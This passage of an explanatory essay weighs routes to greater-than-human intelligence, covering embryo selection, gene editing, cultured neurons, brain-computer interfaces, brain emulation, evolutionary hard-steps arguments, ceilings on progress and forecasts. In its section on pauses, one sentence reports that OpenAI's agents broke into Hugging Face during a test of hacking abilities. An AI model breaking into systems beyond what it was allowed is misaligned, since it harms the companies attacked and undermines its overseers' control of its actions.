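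Chess, Go and the speed of recent progress in mathematics support the view that human intelligence is far below the maximum. The tie between coached debaters and an AI writing at their pace is mild evidence against it, since the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what 50 words can achieve. But the AI may have tied only because it had learned how to argue from people.

The rejected research papers, the clumsiness of robots and the gap in words are consistent with all four views, because each view allows for machines that are still worse than people at something. The research failures could become evidence for a special human ability if stronger models kept making the same mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

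## How far biological intelligence could be improved

Evolution is no longer the only way biological intelligence can change. People have begun to choose embryos by their genes, grow working nerve cells in dishes, connect brains to computers and map the wiring of small brains. If any of these methods advanced far enough, intelligence that began in living cells could exceed that of people today.

### Choosing among embryos

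In fertility treatment, a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and transfers one or two of the resulting embryos. It can also read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, calculate a polygenic score for some trait and transfer the embryo with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, the average gain is roughly

$$G = E_n \times s \times r$$

Here *E*ₙ is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. The spread among siblings is *s*, and *r* is the score's accuracy among them, where 1 is perfect.

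*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considers an ideal score that captures every genetic influence on IQ, and puts *s* at 7.5 points. This follows if genes account for half of the variation in IQ and half of the genetic variation lies within families, since 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. For ten embryos, *E*ₙ is 1.54, so choosing the best one gains about 11.5 points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom reached the same number by simulating 10 million couples.

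Real scores are much less accurate, especially within families. Lin, Procopio and colleagues studied twins born in England and Wales in the 1990s in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (2025). Among unrelated young adults, a polygenic score had a correlation of 0.30 with general cognitive ability. Within pairs of fraternal twins, who are as genetically different as other siblings, the correlation was only 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.08. Much of the score's accuracy among unrelated people comes from differences between families, such as income and parents' education, which are the same for all of a couple's embryos. For adult height, accuracy fell by only 13 per cent within pairs.

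A real score has to predict test results, which also vary among siblings for reasons other than genes. If adult siblings' results have a correlation of 0.5, *s* is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points. With Lin and colleagues' accuracy, the best of ten embryos gains

$$1.54 \times 10.6 \times 0.15 \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

One company that sells embryo screening now claims an accuracy among siblings of about 0.36, or 0.45 after correcting for errors in the short test it used. It keeps the method secret, so outsiders can't check the claim. The table shows the gain each accuracy would give.

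| Embryos | *E*ₙ | Ideal score | Company's score (0.45) | Lin and colleagues' score (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 5.2 |

The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos could add at most about 6 IQ points, even with a perfect polygenic score of the usual kind, which covers only common genetic variants. The company's figure of 7.3 is higher mostly because it counts gains in underlying ability rather than in test results. The essay's limit comes from family studies that used imperfect tests, and the company's accuracy of 0.36, before correction for test error, gives 5.8 points, just under that limit. The essay also reports that a person's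 result typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart.

The gains in the table assume that every embryo is healthy and leads to a birth. A typical treatment cycle yields about five usable embryos, and some of those fail to implant or miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of patients, using the best score available in 2016, and estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

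Individual children would also vary widely around any average gain. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated what would happen if average parents chose the best of ten embryos using a genetic score three times as good as those available then. Even if the parents' IQs were also used in the prediction, 95 per cent of such children would have IQs between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would still be below the population average. The researchers also studied 28 large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

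Companies already sell such scores to parents, but scientists have not agreed how accurate a score must be before anyone uses it to choose an embryo (Live Science, 2026). *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which tested scores for breast cancer risk, advises against using polygenic screening on its own in routine care.

Education and nutrition have done more so far. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many rich countries during the twentieth century, too quickly for genes to be the cause. The rise has since slowed or reversed in some of those countries.

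### Repeating the selection

The gain from one round of embryo selection grows slowly with the number of embryos, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. Shulman and Bostrom therefore proposed iterated embryo selection. Researchers would choose the best embryos, turn some of their cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round would take six months or less, whereas a human generation takes about 29 years.

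Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 24 points with the accuracy that Lin and colleagues found, and at most about 73 with the accuracy the company claims. The real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation, and the score would become less accurate as the embryos came to differ from the people whose DNA researchers used to build it. Avoiding inbreeding would also take many donors, so the children would be only distantly related to the parents who raised them.

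EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making sperm and eggs from stem cells as the main obstacle to the technique. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs from stem cells in 2016 and produced healthy pups from them. In 2025, a team in Oregon reported making 82 human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs. Fewer than a tenth developed for about six days after fertilisation, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes.

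Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects on society. A child who gained 12 IQ points would on average be more capable than their siblings but still within the existing human range, since millions of people alive today would score higher.

### The dispute over editing many variants

Selection can only choose among combinations of the parents' genes, whereas gene editing could change the genes themselves. The best-known tool, CRISPR, finds a chosen DNA sequence and cuts it, and the cell then repairs the cut or inserts a new sequence. According to *Embryo Editing*, editing gives each embryo much the same improvement, so the gain is less dependent on any one embryo surviving than it is with selection.

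The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that people with IQs of about 1,000 are possible in principle. His reasoning is easiest to follow with coins. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each adds the same small amount, and each person has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the better version. The number of better versions then behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, which averages 5,000 and has a standard deviation of

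$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000}}{2} = 50$$

In a simple model, 10,000 genetic differences affect IQ equally and independently, and each person has an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. Someone with all 10,000 better versions would have 5,000 more than average, or 100 standard deviations. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points, so that person's IQ would be about 1,060 points above average. Nobody close to that has ever lived because people almost never inherit more than about 5,250 of the better versions.

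By the same reasoning, turning 500 coins from tails to heads adds 10 standard deviations, or 106 points. *How to Make Superbabies* contrasts 500 such edits with choosing the best of 500 embryos, which it estimates would gain only about 12 points over the parents. Some advocates of editing have estimated the gain from 500 edits at about 50 points, and later at about 85.

These figures depend on knowing which variants to change. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant can predict intelligence just because it sits near another one that affects it. Selection still works in that case because siblings inherit both variants together, but editing the wrong one does nothing. If only a fifth of the edits change a variant that affects intelligence, the gain falls from 106 points to about 21.

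Even if researchers edit the right variants, the gains may not keep adding up. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* suggested that many variants may adjust the same few brain settings, each of which has a best value. Suppose the best number of synapses to remove during childhood were 10 per cent higher than the number most brains remove, and each of 20 edits raised the number removed by 1 per cent. The first ten edits would help, and the next ten would undo the gain.

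Lin and colleagues looked for such a bend and found none. The effect of a higher score was about the same at the top of the range as in the middle. Karavani and colleagues mention an extremely tall professional basketball player whose genetic score for height was more than four standard deviations above average, which suggests that small effects on height also keep adding up at the extremes. But Lin and colleagues' score explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in adults' ability, and no human has ever been 10 standard deviations from the average, so neither result can show what happens there.

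In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, a biologist objects that genes affect more than intelligence. Hsu's 10,000 variants could involve half of all human genes, which also build hearts, livers and immune systems. The biologist compares Hsu to a car designer who chooses every part, including the seats and steering, only for speed. He also asks why intelligence hasn't improved in the last 100,000 years if improving it is so easy, a version of the evolutionary optimality challenge. The ancient DNA evidence weakens this second argument, since genetic scores for test performance seem to have risen after farming began.

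Farm animals provide evidence for both sides. Commercial chickens from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks old as an unselected breed from 1957 when both were fed the same diet. Selective breeding had pushed their weight far beyond the range of their ancestors. But fast-growing chickens also suffer more from lameness and heart failure, because the rest of the body hasn't kept up with their growth.

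The technical obstacles are also large. Biologists have made pigs with 69 edits as kidney donors, but 59 of those edits removed copies of nearly the same viral sequence, which is much easier than making 59 different changes. CRISPR can cut in the wrong place or cause a cell to lose part of a chromosome. Nobody has made hundreds of different edits in a human embryo that went on to develop.

There is good reason to think gene editing could in principle produce many more people at the top of today's range of intelligence. About one person in 30,000 is at least four standard deviations above average, and such people can be healthy. Supporters of very large gains beyond that level rely on an extrapolation that nobody has tested.

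### Neurons outside the body

A brain grown in a laboratory isn't limited by the size of a skull or birth canal. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected it to a simple one-paddle version of the video game Pong.

Electrical pulses gave the neurons the ball's position, with the location of the active electrodes representing one direction and the frequency of the pulses representing the other. The neurons' firing in two other areas of the chip determined whether the paddle moved up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of pulses, and when it missed, they received four seconds of random ones. Kagan and colleagues expected the neurons to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable.

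In a 20-minute session, the neurons hit the ball more often after the first five minutes than during them. Kagan and colleagues also tested chips with no cells, kidney-derived cells that can't fire like neurons, and neurons that played without the feedback, but none of these improved in the same way. The neurons' rallies remained short, however, and they seemed to start again at each new session rather than form a lasting skill. Fuat Balcı and colleagues criticised Kagan's team for calling the cultures sentient, a word that most readers associate with feeling.

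The neurons did learn from very little experience. Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues, some of them from Cortical Labs, gave three standard learning programs the same short period of play, and the neurons improved more. This supports the view that living cells have high sample efficiency. But the programs started from random settings, and with more play they would have become far better than the neurons.

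In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a box costing about $35,000 that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. In early 2026 the company showed a CL1 with about 200,000 neurons playing Doom, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and shoots enemies. An independent programmer, Sean Cole, set up the training in about a week. According to New Scientist, the neurons played better than random firing but much worse than skilled people.

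Cortical Labs announced this result with a video and computer code rather than a peer-reviewed paper with the range of controls used for DishBrain. Doom is too complicated for the chip to show the neurons the whole screen, so ordinary software has to turn the game into pulses and the neurons' firing into moves. That software can learn too. To measure how much the neurons contribute, someone would have to replace their firing with random signals, train the software in the same way and compare the scores.

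Three-dimensional cultures called brain organoids could hold more cells. In 2023 Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University played an organoid 240 recordings of vowels from eight speakers and trained a simple program to identify the speaker from its activity. Accuracy rose from 51 to 78 per cent after two days of exposure. It didn't rise when a drug blocked the synaptic changes through which neurons learn, so the organoid must have contributed to the improvement.

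Organoids stop growing mainly because they have no blood supply. Oxygen spreads only a fraction of a millimetre through living tissue, so cells in the middle of a larger organoid die. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford put human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, and the rats' blood vessels grew into the organoids. The tissue expanded ninefold in three months and filled about a third of one side of the rat's cortex. Engineers haven't yet managed to give organoids a blood supply like this without an animal host.

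Human neurons can last more than 80 years in a living person but only months in a CL1, and people need years to learn most difficult skills. Nobody yet knows how to teach a culture anything complicated, because it has no senses, body or childhood, and trainers can reward it only by changing its electrical input.

The support equipment also cancels the energy savings of using neurons. Thirty CL1 units use about 900 watts, or 30 watts each, which is more than a whole human brain uses. At 800,000 neurons a unit, matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take more than 100,000 units and about 3 megawatts. A larger tank could share the pumps and heaters among far more cells, which would lower this figure. For now, cultured neurons are the least capable of all the routes.

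### What a faster link would add

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain, and some also send signals back. Erler and Müller (2025) write in *AI as IA* that the devices have been used mainly in medicine so far, for example to let paralysed people control wheelchairs, speech synthesisers and robotic limbs by thought. Elon Musk, who founded the interface company Neuralink, hopes brain-computer interfaces will eventually give people superhuman intelligence, but Erler and Müller find it much less clear how that would happen.

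Musk's hope rests on the idea that people think quickly and communicate slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology examined this in 2024 by measuring the rate of human behaviour in bits. An expert typist produces about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces

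$$10 \ \text{characters/s} \times 1 \ \text{bit/character} = 10 \ \text{bits/s}$$

Zheng and Meister estimated that people process about 5 to 50 bits of information a second across very different activities. Champions who memorise a solution to a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded process about 12 bits a second, and expert Tetris players about 7. The eyes take in roughly a billion bits a second.

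Finger speed can't be the main limit, because memorising a Rubik's cube doesn't use the fingers. If people make decisions at only about 10 bits a second, most of the capacity of a faster connection from the brain to a computer would go unused. Zheng and Meister concluded that a healthy person might as well use a telephone. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed, reached about 8 bits a second when moving a cursor with his thoughts, close to the 10 that the company's engineers reached with a mouse. This shows that an interface can restore ordinary speed, but it isn't evidence that an interface can exceed it.

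Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the estimate leaves out most of what brains do. To keep their balance on a rocky path, for example, people continuously adjust dozens of muscles without conscious decisions. An interface might therefore carry far more than 10 bits a second if it used signals for movement or vision. That would help someone control a robot, but it's less clear how it would help with mathematics, where people seem to handle only a few ideas at a time.

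Another possibility is to improve a process inside the brain, such as memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the firing patterns that went with successful remembering in eight epilepsy patients, then stimulated their brains with similar patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so the method may have repaired a weakness that healthy people don't have.

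The largest gains would come from letting a computer do part of the thinking. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which change how a person's own mind works, from tools such as calculators, which do the work instead. A person with an implant linked to a powerful AI system would get much better answers, but so would a person with the same system on a phone. The extra ability would be in the AI system, and the implant would save only the seconds it takes to ask a question. Implants also carry a risk of bleeding, infection and brain damage.

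### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would keep the brain's design and replace its material. Researchers would map every neuron and connection in a particular brain, work out how each one behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. If living cells have no special ability, as the neuron-by-neuron replacement argument suggests, the emulation would think as the original person did.

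Biologists have now mapped far more than the worm's 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. The images took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume of that sample, so images of it in the same detail would fill roughly two billion one-terabyte drives.

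Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to build a working model in 2024. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule for when to fire, and only the wiring differs. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which others would fire to make the fly extend its mouthparts. About nine in ten of its testable predictions agreed with experiments. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated fly, which walked, cleaned itself and fed. But separate controllers produced much of the leg movement, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the wiring alone can produce a fly's behaviour.

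Simulations of larger brains have many more neurons but don't copy any particular animal's brain. A 2025 simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer included 9 million detailed neurons, about as many as a mouse's cortex, and took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. Researchers in Shanghai had already simulated 86 billion very simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. Both used typical patterns of connection because nobody has a complete map of either brain. Neither simulation contains the knowledge that a mouse or a person stores in the strengths of their synapses.

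A wiring map doesn't reveal those strengths directly, although larger synapses tend to be stronger. It also leaves out how each synapse changes with learning and how chemicals that spread through the brain alter whole regions at once. The slow progress in simulating the worm, despite its complete wiring map, suggests that these details matter.

A successful emulation would let us judge the brain's design separately from the living cells that run it. The design might be excellent even if cells were a poor material for it. An emulation would also have the advantages of digital hardware. For example, its owners could make a thousand copies of an emulated person who had already spent 30 years learning physics.

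| Route | Speed of thought | Ceiling | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Same as today's people | A few points from one round, perhaps tens from many | Genes only; each child has to learn from the beginning |
| Editing many variants | Same | Probably the top of today's range; anything beyond is untested | Genes only |
| Cultured neurons | Same | Unknown; simple games so far | New cultures need new training |
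| Brain-computer interface | Same, with quicker access to machines | Set mostly by the machine | The machine's part only |
| Whole brain emulation | Set by the computer | The original person's at first, with room for changes | Exact, including everything learned |

The methods that could raise intelligence the most are also the furthest from working. Clinics can already select embryos, but a child born in 2027 will not turn 25 until 2052, and testing each later improvement takes another childhood. Emulating a human brain would avoid that wait, but it would require a map more than a million times larger than the largest detailed map of mammal cortex so far, and a way to determine the strength of each synapse in the map.

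## Whether something more intelligent is likely to arise on Earth

Better machines, edited genes or a copied brain might each produce something more intelligent than today's people. Whether that will happen depends on how hard the remaining work is, what could stop it and how long civilisation lasts. One long-standing reason to think it will is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

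### The argument from evolution

In the 1970s Moravec compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before people built aeroplanes. Chalmers later put the argument roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical processes.
2. If evolution could do that, engineers probably can too, and before long.
3. So engineers will probably produce human-level AI before long.

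Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument that engineers can create intelligence because evolution did. In the first, engineers rerun evolution on computers. In the second, evolution's success shows only that creating intelligence is not extremely hard, so engineers should be able to do it by some method of their own.

Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation. The world has about 10^19 insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, together they would have 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom raise this to 10^25 to include other animals. They calculate that simulating a billion years of these nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. Their inputs suggest a minimum nearer 10^34, but even 10^31 is about six trillion times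 the speed of the Frontier supercomputer.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection acts mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether avoiding this waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, so they doubted that this version of the argument works. The argument also matters less now than it did in 2012, because engineers built today's AI systems by training networks on human writing and checked answers, not by rerunning evolution.

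The other version avoids these calculations, but it assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

### Why evolution's success proves little

People can't tell how hard it was for human-level intelligence to evolve just from the fact that it evolved on Earth, much as someone who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

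How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin flip determines how many people wake up in numbered rooms: ten for heads, a thousand for tails. Someone wakes up in room 7 and wonders how it landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the group of observers they belong to. After heads, everyone is in rooms 1 to 10, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so someone in one of those rooms should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, which cancels the evidence from the room number and makes heads and tails equally likely.

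Applied to planets, the self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many civilisations like ours. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. They also note that, under this assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that it exists, which many people find hard to accept.

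Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we cannot infer how hard it was for humans to evolve from the fact that they did. Evidence of the difficulty has to come from events that were not necessary for humans to exist.

### Octopuses, crows and whales

Intelligence in other lineages is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Human observers could exist only if it evolved among their own ancestors, but it did not have to evolve anywhere else. If clever animals appeared separately several times, that level of intelligence was probably not very hard to evolve.

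Intelligence evolved separately in humans, octopuses, crows, elephants, and whales, including dolphins. The wormlike ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, and the human and crow lineages separated about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

Shared ancestry weakens this evidence, because all these animals inherited neurons. If neurons evolved only once, their origin could have been extraordinarily lucky. Some biologists think comb jellies, a group of simple sea animals, evolved neurons separately, but others dispute it. A crow's brain might also work in a way that could never develop into anything like a human's, just as a chess program can't develop into a general thinker. In slides for a talk, Shulman set out three explanations that fit the evidence: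 human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple nervous systems, the step from apes or crows to humans may be very hard, or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good brain plan by luck.

No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to reach, because the first species to build a civilisation may prevent others from doing so. Homo sapiens is the dominant toolmaker and has outlived every other kind of human.

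Machines that can write and prove theorems learned to do so from human writing, so they started with the results of the step from apes to humans. Their success is therefore little evidence of how hard that step was for evolution, though engineers don't have to start from scratch either.

### Hard steps

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun's growing brightness will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. Intelligence therefore took most of the available time to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this late appearance is a sign that intelligence is rare.

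Carter starts from the fact that the speed of evolution is unrelated to how long a star lasts. It would therefore be a coincidence if the time intelligence typically needs to evolve were about the same as a planet's habitable period. If it typically needed far less time, it should have appeared early in Earth's history. It didn't, so it probably needs far more, and most planets like Earth never produce it.

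Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the development of eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up animals and plants, as an example. If there are *n* hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of finishing them by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets where intelligence appears at some point during a habitable period *T*, the share where it has appeared by time *t* is therefore

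$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

For Earth, *t* is about 4.5 billion years and *T* about 5.6 billion.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | About 1 in 3 billion |

A handful of hard steps fits Earth's history well, but hundreds do not. The economist Robin Hanson explained why the dates of the steps reveal little about how hard each one was. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and some of the locks would usually take ten hours or even a million years. In the rare attempts that succeed, the hard locks all open unusually quickly and take about the same time on average, so the times from those attempts would reveal little about which lock was harder.

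Under this model, most of the hard steps probably happened long before humans evolved. If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced human intelligence, the other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step probably happened in that period. If so, engineers building a mind probably don't have to reproduce a long series of lucky accidents from recent brain evolution.

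In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues reject the premise that there were any hard steps. They argue that humans, and some of the organisms that had to come before them, could not have evolved until conditions on Earth changed. For example, the early atmosphere had almost no oxygen, which large, active animals need. On this view, humans evolved "on time", neither early nor late.

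Mills and colleagues also need to explain why steps such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once. The first lineage to take a step may have kept others from taking it, or other lineages may have taken the same step but died out without leaving a trace. Lead author Dan Mills told Reuters that hard steps "may not actually exist", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*.

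The two models can be combined. Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?* estimates that about three to nine hard steps explain the timing reasonably well, and that fewer are needed if evolution spent some of the time waiting for suitable conditions. Mills and colleagues' hypothesis better supports the argument from evolution, because it makes human intelligence a fairly ordinary result once conditions allow it. Carter's model is also compatible with the argument if the lucky part was the origin of complex cells, which engineers don't need to reproduce. But neither model shows how far intelligence can exceed the human level.

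### A ceiling reached early

Progress could stop below the human level, or just above it. People who expect rapid progress often rely on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. If a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists six kinds of ceiling that such a process could reach.

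| Kind of ceiling | Why it might apply | Could it hold machines below the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must run experiments and can't predict chaotic systems | No, because people are already below it |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star | No, because a brain reaches the human level on 20 watts |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below physical limits | Possibly, until people build something else |
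| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far from the best method | Possibly, until people find another method |
| Training data | Much knowledge is hard to put into words | Possibly, in the fields that lack data |
| Earlier limits | The first AI may be unable to improve itself much | Possibly, but people could continue the work |

The last column is an addition to Ord's list. It is based on the existence of human brains, which means that any ceiling below the human level must be a limit of a particular method or material, or of what the builders of a system know. Such a ceiling could last a long time, but it would not be permanent if people kept looking for alternatives.

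Ord also argues that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on its generation time, which is how long a system takes to produce an improved successor. In a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, researchers who run on computers double the speed of those computers in two years. At twice the speed, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

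Real generation times can't shrink to zero, because engineers still have to build factories, train models and wait for experiments. Suppose the shortest possible doubling took three months. The first four doublings would take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 45 months in all. After that, speed would increase sixteenfold a year but never become infinite. Ord expects progress to speed up, settle into steady exponential growth and finally level off. He also warns that a measure can rise steeply without machines becoming better at everything. For example, a machine that makes fewer and fewer mistakes on one kind of task will eventually do it perfectly, but it might still be bad at others.

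Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible ceiling much closer to the human level, which they call the abstraction barrier. Machines that learn mainly from human writing may be able to combine human concepts but not invent fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a language model trained on everything people had written before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The 2026 results in mathematics don't settle whether machines can invent such concepts, because many combined existing methods. But even if every machine remained near the human level, millions of them working together could surpass any person or organisation.

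### Shortages of power, chips and data

AI developers may also run out of the resources they need to keep scaling up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Three trends multiply together to produce this:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a task to about a third.

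Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. At 2.5 times a year, $100 billion would become about $950 trillion in ten years, roughly eight times what the world economy produces in a year. Power stations, chip factories and suitable sites would probably run short before then. But even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still make a fixed task about four times cheaper each year, by Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

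Those improvements could also slow. Economists calculated in a 2020 study that keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini cite the study's finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Genewein and colleagues reply that, once machines can do research, a company can run 20 times as many of them within weeks by adding chips. This would help most with work done on computers and least with experiments that take a fixed time.

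Shortages are a good reason to expect delays, but they don't give much reason to think nothing smarter will ever arise, because machines could eventually surpass people even if they improved more slowly than they do today.

### Why a pause is not a permanent stop

People could also choose to stop building more intelligent AI, and in 2026 companies paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it had more safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI could still publish its 722 mathematics manuscripts eleven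 days after news of that pause, because the model that wrote them already existed.

A pause delays progress and gives people time to make systems safer. A permanent stop would have to hold in every country and survive wars, elections and new discoveries. It would also become harder to enforce if computing kept getting cheaper, because a university department or a criminal gang might one day be able to afford work that only a few companies can afford today. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict research on chips and algorithms as well as the training of large models.

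International limits on technology have a mixed record. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, but the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons on a large scale after signing the treaty that banned them. Genewein and colleagues point out that countries that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose influence to those that adopt it. But they also think serious accidents could make further development politically impossible.

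Even a very stable ban would probably end eventually. With a constant 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would last about 1,000 years on average and have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the risk might fall over time if a world government with excellent surveillance became harder to overthrow, which is the most plausible way for a halt to become permanent.

Greater intelligence isn't inevitable just because enforcement is difficult. Fisher and Severini criticise thinkers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who treats accelerating technological progress as humanity's destiny. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have also extrapolated wrongly. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off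 curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures for progress. It could slow because obstacles multiply faster than innovations, continue steadily because the two keep pace, or accelerate because each innovation makes the next one easier. They argue that we can't tell from past evidence which will happen. They add that the belief that superintelligence is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, since companies and governments that expect someone to build it have a strong reason to build it first. People therefore have some control over the outcome.

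### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when machines will match people depend heavily on what counts as matching them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much stricter standard than matching the median person.

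The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, expects it in 2047. Combining the two expert figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

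Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, give earlier dates for easier targets. On 26 July 2026 they expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and do well on tests of language and school mathematics. It must also learn a difficult video game from less than 100 hours of play. The forecasters expected the first "general" AI system in October 2032. That system must pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

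Much of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from these definitions. A machine could pass all of Metaculus' tests and still be a worse lawyer or manager than most professionals. The forecasts also predate the autumn's results in mathematics, and none of them is for superintelligence.

Fisher and Severini give a reason to be cautious about expert surveys in general, which is that experts who already think AGI is a serious prospect are more likely to answer questions about it. In the surveys Bostrom used in 2014, about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences organised by the people running the surveys, and only 31 per cent of those invited replied.

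### An illustrative calculation

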